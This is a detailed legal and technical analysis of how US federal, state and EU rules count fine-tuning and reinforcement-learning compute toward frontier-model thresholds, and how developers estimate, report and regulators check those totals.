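Open-weight models needed no licence, however large they were, which made closed models built on them difficult to classify. If the compute used to train the open model always counted, a company that lightly fine-tuned a large open model and kept the result private would need a licence to export it, although anyone could download nearly the same parameters. If that compute never counted, a developer could add a great deal of training to an open model and export the result without a licence.

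The rule addressed this by setting a minimum for the additional training. According to Perkins Coie, a closed model derived from an open one was subject to control if the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25% of the total. The two figures are equal for a model exactly at the threshold of 10^26 operations.

This provision implies that both the original compute and the later training counted. If only the later training counted, a derived model would reach 10^26 operations only when the modification alone took that much, and the figure of 2.5 × 10^25 would have no purpose. It seems unlikely that this figure was a separate, lower threshold for derived models, because the rule would then have controlled a derived model with a total of 6 × 10^25 operations but not a closed model trained from scratch with 9 × 10^25.

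Both companies in the example would therefore have needed a licence to export their private models, unless an exception applied. Each added 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the fixed figure and is a third of the final total. If Company B had added 10^25 operations to an open model of 1.2 × 10^26, the addition would have been well below both figures.

The European Commission later adopted a similar idea in its one-third criterion, but uses it to determine whether someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. The American minimum determined whether a particular set of parameters could be exported without a licence, whoever had trained them.

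Cloud companies would have found the rule harder to apply. A company in an allied country that used the main exception to obtain advanced chips had to certify that it wouldn't give certain foreign customers enough computing power to train a model covered by 4E091. The rule also added such services to the bureau's list of warning signs for exporters, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. If Company B rented its chips, the cloud company could measure the 4 × 10^25 operations it supplied. But to work out whether the resulting model would be covered, it would also have to know which model Company B started from and how much compute that model had taken.

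The control on weights never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau promised to publish a formal notice in the Federal Register and to issue a replacement rule later.

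### Federal proposals in late 2026

As of October 2026, no federal rule in force appears to define a model by its training compute, but at least two bills would. The more detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further progress as of September.

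The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Reinforcement learning compute naturally includes generating rollouts as well as updating parameters. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

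Company A's private model is therefore a frontier model under the bill. Company B's probably is too, because the "preceding foundation model" doesn't have to be the developer's own. The bill is clearer on both questions than the executive order or the proposed reporting rule was.

| Instrument | Is post-training added? | Does a modifier inherit the original total? | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
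| Executive Order 14110 | No rule; probably yes | No rule | Probably covered | Unclear |
| Proposed reporting rule | Counts as training, but no rule on adding stages | No rule; probably not | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Export control | Yes, by implication | Yes for closed models built on open ones, above a minimum | Covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Probably yes, with no minimum | Covered | Probably covered |

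The phrase "other substantial modification" may mean that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count only when they are substantial. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Such changes may use no training compute. The definition is also circular here, because only a frontier model can be substantially modified, but the compute used for modifications helps determine whether a model is a frontier model. The simplest reading is that all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, which could settle the question.

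Since the bill sets no minimum for fine-tuning compute, even a very small amount of fine-tuning on an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would produce another frontier model. The bill protects small modifiers through financial thresholds. Only a "large frontier developer" would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. To be one, a company and its affiliates must have had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

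This spares research groups and small companies, but it could also spare Company B. Its modification would cost $28 million at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, Company B could make a frontier model and have neither duty. A company with a billion-dollar AI budget would have both duties after a trivial modification, though it would probably already have them because of its other models.

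The Commerce Department would have to review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it by regulation, but not lower it. In doing so, it would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. These advances are often a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations matched the capability of today's models trained with 10^26, only Congress could bring it under the Act.

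The Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 also uses a threshold of 10^26. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, developers above it would have to submit their systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million per day of violation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the threshold as covering the total computing power used to train a system. This suggests post-training counts, but a news report's paraphrase is weak evidence of how a court would read the bill. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

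A federal law could also displace the definitions that states have adopted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would for three years restrict state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It calls the draft's prospects uncertain.

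## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws count?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for developers of "frontier models", with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Unlike the federal executive order, each law expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. None of the three has a clear rule for a company that modifies someone else's model, though an earlier California bill, SB 1047, did.

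### Fine-tuned models under SB 1047

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Its treatment of fine-tuned models changed as the bill moved through the legislature.

An early version of the bill compared the compute used for fine-tuning with that used for the original training, much as the EU's one-third criterion does. A modified copy of a model was a "derivative", and the original developer's duties extended to it, unless the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute. Above 25%, the company that did the fine-tuning was responsible instead, if the new model met the bill's general definition.

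A later version replaced the percentage with a fixed amount of 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that used at least that much to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model. If it used less, the original developer stayed responsible. An amendment in August 2024 added the condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

For an original model at the threshold, the two rules give similar results, since 25% of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25. They differ much more for larger models. If the original took 5 × 10^26 operations, a company could use 1.25 × 10^26 under the percentage rule before becoming responsible, but only 3 × 10^25, or 6% of the original, under the fixed rule. The fixed rule was also easier to apply, because the company needed to know only its own compute and whether the original was a covered model.

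The cost floor would have made little difference at first. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $21 million, so the floor would have started to matter once the price of compute fell by more than half.

Both versions kept the original developer responsible for small modifications. This was hard on developers of open-weight models, who can't control what other people do with the parameters, but it made someone responsible for every version of a covered model. The later clause didn't cover a company that added 4 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 8 × 10^25, because the original wasn't a covered model, even though the total was 1.2 × 10^26.

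### What SB 53 adds up

California's next attempt, *SB 53* (2025), became law when Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with no separate threshold for fine-tuning. The total must include the original training run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" that the developer makes to a "preceding foundation model". If a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model.

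SB 53 settles which stages count, but it has no equivalent of the European Commission's annex explaining what each stage includes. Generating rollouts almost certainly counts, since reinforcement learning can't happen without them. Synthetic data is less certain, because a developer could argue that generating text for a later training run is preparation and not part of the run. The Commission would count it if the text stayed private. Failed experiments don't seem to count under SB 53, because they are neither the original run nor a change to the model it produced.

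The phrase "other material modifications" also causes some doubt, because it could imply that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count only when they are material, a term the law doesn't define. But the word "any" before "subsequent fine-tuning" suggests that all of it counts. The difference is small for a company training its own model, since an immaterial amount of fine-tuning will rarely take the total over the threshold.

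The law uses a different phrase, "substantially modified", to decide when a developer must publish a new transparency report. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A round of reinforcement learning can therefore count toward the 10^26 operations without requiring a new report.

### When a company becomes a frontier developer

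SB 53 imposes its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold.

The words about starting and intending cover developers whose training has only just begun, when the model can't yet have exceeded 10^26 operations. A company that starts pre-training with a plan for 8 × 10^25 operations, followed by 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, is a frontier developer from the first day. If it decides on the reinforcement learning only after pre-training, it becomes one when it makes that decision. An intention is harder to prove than a quantity of compute, but budgets and chip reservations would usually be good evidence of it.

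Early status matters most for employees, because the law's whistleblower protections cover risks from a frontier developer's foundation models and so can apply while a model is still in training. The duty to report safety incidents concerns frontier models. Read strictly, it wouldn't apply to an incident with a model that had reached only 5 × 10^25 operations, even if the company planned to continue to 2 × 10^26.

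A company can also start a large run and abandon it. If it planned 1.2 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 9 × 10^25, it intended to cross the threshold, but no frontier model ever existed. The definition has no provision for ending the company's status as a frontier developer in this case, though it would be odd for that status to last indefinitely because of a plan the company had dropped.

A frontier developer's duties also depend on its revenue. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send summaries to the state of any assessments of risks from using its models internally. Other frontier developers must publish only basic information,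 such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers.

The revenue test counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations has the lighter duties, while a bank or supermarket chain that qualified as a frontier developer would have the heavier ones. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that failed to publish its report would break the law but wouldn't face them.

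### An open-weight model of 1.5 × 10^26 operations

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and publishes the parameters. Another firm downloads them, applies 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, and offers the result to customers in California. The total is

(1.5 × 10^26) + 10^24 = 1.51 × 10^26 operations.

The firm contributed less than 1% of this. In the EU, it would need to use more than 5 × 10^25 operations to meet the one-third criterion. SB 53 has no such minimum, so the firm's status under that law depends on whether the original developer's compute counts toward the firm's total.

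The argument for inheritance starts from the definition of a frontier model. The total must include "the original training run", and the "preceding foundation model" doesn't have to be the developer's own, so the firm has trained a model with a total above 10^26. The definition of a frontier developer uses this count, so the firm arguably meets the threshold if the original run is included. Courts must also interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to make the risks of the most advanced models visible. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the count as cumulative compute from initial training and later modifications, though this doesn't settle whose compute it is.

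The argument against inheritance is that someone who trained a frontier model is a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. This firm has used 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the required amount, so on this reading it sells a frontier model without being a frontier developer. The phrase is easy to miss because summaries of the law tend to shorten the definition. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, defines frontier developers only as people who trained a frontier model or initiated its training.

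The legislative history supports this reading. The bill analysis *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required to meet that threshold". A small firm that can afford only 10^24 operations doesn't have that access. In its findings, the legislature mentions "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and suggests that further legislation may be needed later for such companies.

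The committee's analysis is better evidence of whom the legislature had in mind than of how to count compute. The enacted definition concerns compute that a person has used or intends to use, not compute that the person could use. If access were the test, a large AI company that used 10^24 operations on someone else's open model might be a frontier developer of the result, while a small firm that did the same thing would not. The analysis also misstates SB 1047's threshold as a number of operations per second.

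Even so, the reading without inheritance is stronger in California. The law connects the quantity of compute to the person, and anyone defending the inheritance reading has to explain how the firm "used" operations that another company performed before the firm was involved. Inheritance would also turn anyone who published a lightly fine-tuned copy of this open model into a frontier developer. A supermarket chain that did so would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

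A defender of inheritance could answer that most firms would owe only a short public notice, and that a modest amount of reinforcement learning can make a model considerably more dangerous. The firm could then argue that its change wasn't "material", but that argument would be weak if the training had removed the model's safeguards.

If the firm doesn't inherit the total, the original developer still has duties for the model it released. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for modification, so a large developer's risk assessment should probably cover the foreseeable ways others might change a model. But the original developer may never learn of this particular modification.

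The gap is wider when the original model is below the threshold. Suppose one company trains an open model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25. The resulting model is a frontier model, with a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used more than 10^26. It therefore has no frontier developer unless the second company inherits the first's compute, in which case the second company is responsible. SB 1047's fine-tuning clause had much the same gap, and the later drafting didn't close it.

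### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to an alert on JD Supra, the original version defined a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. The Act also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", which meant using a frontier model or its output to train a smaller model with similar capabilities. For the smaller model, the threshold was $5 million of compute.

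At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fourteenth of the main threshold. A company that spent $5.6 million on 8 × 10^24 operations to train a small model on a frontier model's answers would therefore have been covered if the two models had similar capabilities.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, removes the distillation clause. It repeals the original article and replaces it with one whose definitions mention neither distillation nor the cost of training. Some published guidance is out of date. An alert in the National Law Review combines the $500 million revenue test from the amendments with the old cost test and distillation clause, but the enacted text has only the revenue test.

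The smaller model in the example is therefore outside the final Act. A regulator could argue that the larger model was a "preceding foundation model" and that its training compute should be added, but the company applied its training to the smaller model and left the larger one unchanged. The legislature also removed a rule that covered exactly this situation, which makes it difficult to interpret the Act as still containing that rule.

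New York's amended definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer use the same wording as California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test. The firm that adds 10^24 operations to an open model therefore has the same arguments in New York. The phrase "the person has used, or intends to use" again favours the view that the open model's original training compute doesn't count toward the firm's total. California's committee analysis carries less weight here because it explains another state's bill. A New York court might still consult it, since the legislature copied the language.

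Some provisions outside the definition of a frontier model could affect companies that modify models:

- The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. A university group that fine-tunes a frontier model for research is exempt whether or not it would inherit the total. California's law has no equivalent exemption.
- The Act defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If a parent company trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and its subsidiary added 4 × 10^25 under a joint plan, the state could treat them as one person who used 1.2 × 10^26. California's law mentions affiliates only in the revenue test, so dividing the work between two companies might succeed there.
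- A large developer may argue that someone else is responsible for a harm. The original developer of an open model could use this provision to blame a company that modified it, even if that company had no duties under the Act.

The New York State Senate's codified *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

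### Illinois SB 315

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its definition of a frontier model is the same as California's, including the list of training stages. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

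Illinois's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who trains, or starts training, a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. It leaves out the words "the person has used, or intends to use", which are the best argument against inheritance in California and New York.

The reading that a firm inherits the original run's compute is therefore easier to defend in Illinois. The firm in the example trains a frontier model, and under the specifications the quantity of compute includes the original run. The firm can answer that "using computing power" describes what the person does when it trains, and that it used only 10^24 operations. Both readings are grammatical. The missing words may also have been cut only to shorten the sentence, since the rest of the definitions follow California's so closely. A company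 in this position should probably assume it might inherit the total, particularly if it could need an annual audit because its revenues are above $500 million.

Illinois legislators considered a rule for modified models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, covered cases where an "unaffiliated person" creates a "modified or derivative version" of a frontier model. In such cases, the person who originally trained the model would not be a frontier developer, but the person who created the new version would be if they met the definition's requirements with respect to that version.

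These sentences wouldn't have resolved the example. The rule for the modifier only repeated that someone who meets the definition is covered, without specifying whether the original 1.5 × 10^26 operations count toward meeting it. The rule for the original developer was more useful, since it was presumably meant to relieve that developer of responsibility for other people's versions. But it wasn't expressly limited to those versions, so under a literal reading, the developer of an open-weight model could have lost its status as a frontier developer as soon as someone else fine-tuned the model.

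The Illinois General Assembly removed both sentences before it produced the engrossed bill, the official text as amended, and they aren't in the enacted law. A company that modifies a model could argue that legislators refused to make modifiers responsible. The state could argue that they dropped the sentence about modifiers because it was unnecessary. Neither argument is strong, because legislators also removed a protection for original developers. The deletion is better evidence about original developers, who can't claim an exemption that the legislature considered and left out.

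Illinois's definition of a person also includes a group acting in concert, so two companies couldn't easily avoid the threshold by splitting a training plan between them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must file a disclosure statement from that date, but they don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until a year later.

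### Reviews of the definitions

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered, but amendments replaced that power with the annual review.

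The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives two reasons for the review. More efficient training may reduce the compute needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm, and compute may stop being the best indicator of that risk. The department can therefore recommend criteria based on capabilities as well as a different compute threshold.

SB 53 also requires the department to consider whether the definitions are simple, whether people outside the company can verify them, and whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them. The department must follow any definition in federal law or regulations, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. A federal definition like the one in the FRONTIER Act would help little with modified models, because its language about a "preceding foundation model" is almost the same as SB 53's.

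These criteria mostly weigh against counting the original model's compute toward the total of a company that modifies it. A company knows how much compute it plans to use on reinforcement learning, but it may not know whether an open model took 8 × 10^25 operations or 1.2 × 10^26. If the original compute counts, the company has to estimate another company's training run to tell whether the law covers it. A rule based only on the company's own compute is simpler, but it leaves some models above the threshold with no responsible developer. The department could recommend a minimum amount of compute for modifications, as SB 1047 and the federal export control had, so that the law covers larger modifications but not a firm that adds 10^24 operations.

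New York's new office for frontier AI, part of the Department of Financial Services, must include any recommended changes to the state's law in an annual report starting in January 2028. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security must do the same for Illinois's law from January 2029.

### The state laws compared

California, New York and Illinois seem to be the only states that have enacted a compute definition of this kind. The law firms that analysed the Illinois Act in July 2026 compared it only with the California and New York laws, which suggests there were no others at the time. The table includes SB 1047 for comparison.

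| Law | Threshold | Post-training included? | Rule for third-party modifiers | Revenue or cost test | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, final version | Over 10^26 operations | Separate test for fine-tuning a covered model | Modifier responsible from 3 × 10^25 operations | Over $100 million for training; over $10 million for fine-tuning | Never; vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Yes | None; probably doesn't inherit the original total | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 |
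| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 operations | Yes | None; same wording as California | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Yes | None; unclear whether the modifier inherits the total | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

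## How is the total estimated, reported and checked?

Developers can estimate training compute from records of the chips they used, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. The European Commission describes both methods in its guidelines and lets providers use either, or any other method that is accurate enough. Reinforcement learning makes both methods less reliable, and regulators have few ways to check the result.

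### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the average share of that peak speed the chips achieved.

One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. Chip-hours already combine N and L, so N × L is 370,000 × 3,600, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. With a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is

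(1.33 × 10^9) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The guidelines give 6.5 × 10^23, apparently rounded down. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

Utilisation is the weakest input. Another of the Commission's examples, an image model, took 200,000 hours on A100 chips. At 50% utilisation its total is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the level for general-purpose models, but at 45% it would be 9.7 × 10^22, just below. A provider can measure its own utilisation, but monitoring tools often report the share of time a chip was busy, which can be close to 100% while the chip does arithmetic at a third of its peak speed. A direct measurement of arithmetic includes repeated calculations, which the Commission lets providers leave out. If a training program recalculates a whole forward pass, the provider can subtract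 a quarter of the measured total.

### Estimating from the model's design

The architecture method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For a dense language model, this gives 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Repeated tokens count toward D each time, so a model in the Commission's annex that trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens has a D of about 10 trillion.

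This method gives a separate figure for each training stage, which a record of chip-hours may not. But checking it requires details of the model and its data that companies usually keep secret. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simpler, reveals less and works for any training technique. However, it can't measure computation on someone else's chips, such as when a provider buys training text generated by another company's model.

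For 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. The Commission asks for only one estimate, but Erben and colleagues would have providers report both and would use their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower one. If the estimates were 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the harmonic mean would be 9.3 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, while the ordinary average would be 1.05 × 10^25, above it.

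### Why reinforcement learning is harder to measure

In pre-training, all the chips do much the same work for weeks or months, so a single value of U can describe the run. In reinforcement learning, some chips may generate rollouts while others update the parameters. Suppose a provider uses 12,000 H100s for 30 days (2.59 × 10^6 seconds). Of these, 8,000 generate rollouts at 5% of peak speed and 4,000 do updates at 30%:

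- generation: 8,000 × (2.59 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.05 ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- updates: 4,000 × (2.59 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.30 ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 4.1 × 10^24. If the provider applied the 30% to all 12,000 chips, it would get 9.2 × 10^24, more than twice the true figure. If it recorded only the chips that did updates, it would miss a quarter of the total.

Generation and updates can also share chips. If they take turns, the provider can time each separately. If they run at the same time, perhaps with 8-bit numbers for generation and 16-bit for updates, standard tools can't measure how much of the chip each used. Erben and colleagues advise using the smaller format's peak speed for both, which may overstate the total.

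The architecture method avoids these problems but needs the number of tokens. A developer chooses how much text to use before pre-training, but when it chooses the number of reinforcement-learning rollouts, it can't know how long they will be. For example, a developer might pre-train a model with 100 billion parameters using 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, then plan 50 million rollouts with an expected average of 8,000 tokens, or 400 billion tokens in all. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, reinforcement learning would bring the total to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the rollouts grow longer during training and average 28,000 tokens, they contain 1.4 trillion tokens in all, and the total is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

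This is mostly a problem for forecasts. After the run, the provider can count every token from its logs, so the architecture method is probably better for reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they had little information about how developers train reasoning models, and that definitive guidance would need more technical detail.

### The 30% margin and number formats

The Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Within this margin, a reported figure of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP could mean a true total anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. For any estimate from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

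The 30% margin doesn't move the threshold. A provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 has to notify the Commission, even though the true total could be as low as 7.7 × 10^24. The wording leaves some room for abuse, because a provider that believes its total is 1.2 × 10^25 could report 9.5 × 10^24 and still be within the margin. But that figure would hardly be its best judgement, and the Commission expects notification whenever a provider can foresee that its model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold. Providers also have to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty, which would make a deliberately low estimate easier to spot.

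Because the 30% margin applies to the total, the estimate for a small stage can be very uncertain. Suppose a provider knows that pre-training took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP but can estimate its reinforcement-learning compute, about 1.1 × 10^24, only to within a factor of two. The true total is then between 9.6 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25, which is within 30% of the estimate. If each stage took about 5 × 10^24, the same uncertainty about reinforcement learning would put the true total between 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25, and the upper end of that range is outside the margin. Developers that rely heavily on reinforcement learning will therefore need better records of the compute it uses.

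The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Changing from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can halve the training time, but the total stays the same. With the hardware method, the provider must use the chip's 8-bit peak speed, which on an H100 is twice the 16-bit speed. Erben and colleagues support equal counting because models trained with the same number of operations in either format perform almost equally well.

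They are less consistent about models with one-bit parameters, which replace most multiplications with additions. They calculate from the energy saved that the 6 in 6PD could fall to 0.16, so a model with a nominal total of 10^26 FLOP would count as only 2.7 × 10^24. This treats saved energy as saved operations, although an addition is still an operation. The treatment of integer arithmetic is also uncertain. The American state laws mention it but the AI Act doesn't, so a provider could argue that rollouts generated with integers don't count under the Act.

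### When a provider has to notify the Commission

Providers reserve chips and money before pre-training, so the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative total, including any planned post-training, before pre-training starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. If it doesn't, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle. The two weeks then start when the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

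According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has a rough idea of the model's size and the available chips three to twelve months before pre-training. Small experiments two to six weeks before pre-training make the estimate more reliable. In the last two weeks, the developer fixes the settings and commits the chips, and Erben and colleagues think it should notify then. They also suggest further reports after training and once the model is final, but the guidelines don't include such a schedule.

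If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the provider. The duties for such models then apply from the date the model met the condition, even if the Commission found out later.

### When post-training takes a model over the threshold

The model in the earlier example used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. If the provider planned from the start to add 1.12 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it has to notify the Commission before pre-training. If it had no such plan, it could release the model without notifying. If it then approves the reinforcement learning on 10 September, months after release, it knows that the total will reach 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and has until 24 September to notify, even if the reinforcement learning doesn't start until October.

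The date is less clear if the provider approves a smaller run of 400 billion tokens and the rollouts turn out longer than expected. The model reaches the threshold at 1.25 trillion rollout tokens, but the two weeks start earlier, when the provider projects that the model will reach it.

Regulators can get very little warning of post-training. Erben and colleagues point out that a provider extending an existing model can skip the design work and may need fewer experiments. At the rate of the 12,000 chips in the earlier example, the 1.12 × 10^24 FLOP would take about eight days. The provider could finish before the two-week notification deadline, and only the requirement to notify "without delay" would oblige it to do so sooner.

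A licence to train would be harder to adapt to later training than a duty to notify. The EU and the three American states don't require a licence, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, and four include approval by an authority before training. Suppose such an authority approves 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training because the total is below a limit of 10^25. Reinforcement learning can later take the same model over the limit, so the authority must either forecast all later training when it grants the licence or require a new decision before the total passes a stated figure.

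If the licence relies on a forecast, the developer will probably ask for a generous allowance, perhaps 2 × 10^25, because it doesn't know how long reinforcement learning will remain worthwhile. The authority would then approve training that nobody has planned in detail. If the authority instead reopens the licence for each large round of post-training, it has to make more decisions, but it can test the existing model before each one. Reopening is therefore better for reinforcement learning, at least while the developer controls every copy. If the parameters are public, other people can continue the training without the developer's licence.

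### Seven accounting principles

Totals from different developers are comparable only if they include the same things. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs of a project, including discarded versions of the model.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer obtained free from others.
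3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if it doesn't make the model more capable.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly.

The second principle needs an exception for resources that the same developer published recently, for example in the six months before the project began. Otherwise a developer could publish a partly trained model, download it again and restart the compute count at zero.

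For a distilled model, the Commission's guidelines leave out the compute used to train the parent model, while Casper and colleagues' principles would include it. A small model distilled with 5 × 10^24 FLOP from a parent trained with 5 × 10^25 would then have a total of 5.5 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. Casper and colleagues argue that the parent is essential to what the smaller model can do, and that developers would move compute into any activity the rules exempt.

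One example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from R1. DeepSeek's reported cost of under $6 million for V3 left out R1's training. The example is weaker than it seemed in early 2025, because DeepSeek later disclosed that R1 and R1-Zero together took only about 5% as many chip-hours as V3.

There is also a good argument for the Commission's rule. A company can distil one parent model into twenty small ones, and under the first principle the parent's full 5 × 10^25 FLOP would count toward each one, even if most were much less capable. An itemised report would help, because the provider could list the parent's compute without adding it to the total, and the regulator could decide whether the smaller model deserved attention. The guidelines require no notification for a model below the threshold, so the Commission may not learn that the model had such a parent.

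Casper and colleagues suggest using market prices to estimate the compute used by other companies' models. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, a provider that paid $1 million for generated text would count about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate would often be too high because the fee also covers the seller's profit, but it would help providers follow the Commission's rule on private synthetic data.

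### Checking a declared total

Erben and colleagues discuss several ways to detect a provider that understates its total. The easiest is to compare a hardware estimate with an architecture estimate, and perhaps with a third based on energy use. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The Commission can demand the necessary documents.

That test is far too coarse for post-training. If a provider leaves out a reinforcement-learning stage as large as pre-training, its total is wrong by only a factor of two, and honest estimates can differ by that much. The provider also supplies the figures, so a consistent set of false ones would pass. Even when the provider reports honestly, the two methods may agree only because both rely on the same 6P estimate. Developers often calculate utilisation by multiplying tokens per second by 6P and dividing by the chips' peak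 speed. If the provider puts that value into N × L × H × U, the formula reduces to 6PD.

Cloud companies could supply independent data on how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how they were connected. The data would give an upper limit on the compute used for training. They would probably reveal a large pre-training run, but generating rollouts looks much like serving users and needn't happen in one place. A developer could also divide the work among several cloud companies. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need cooperation from other countries or from the companies.

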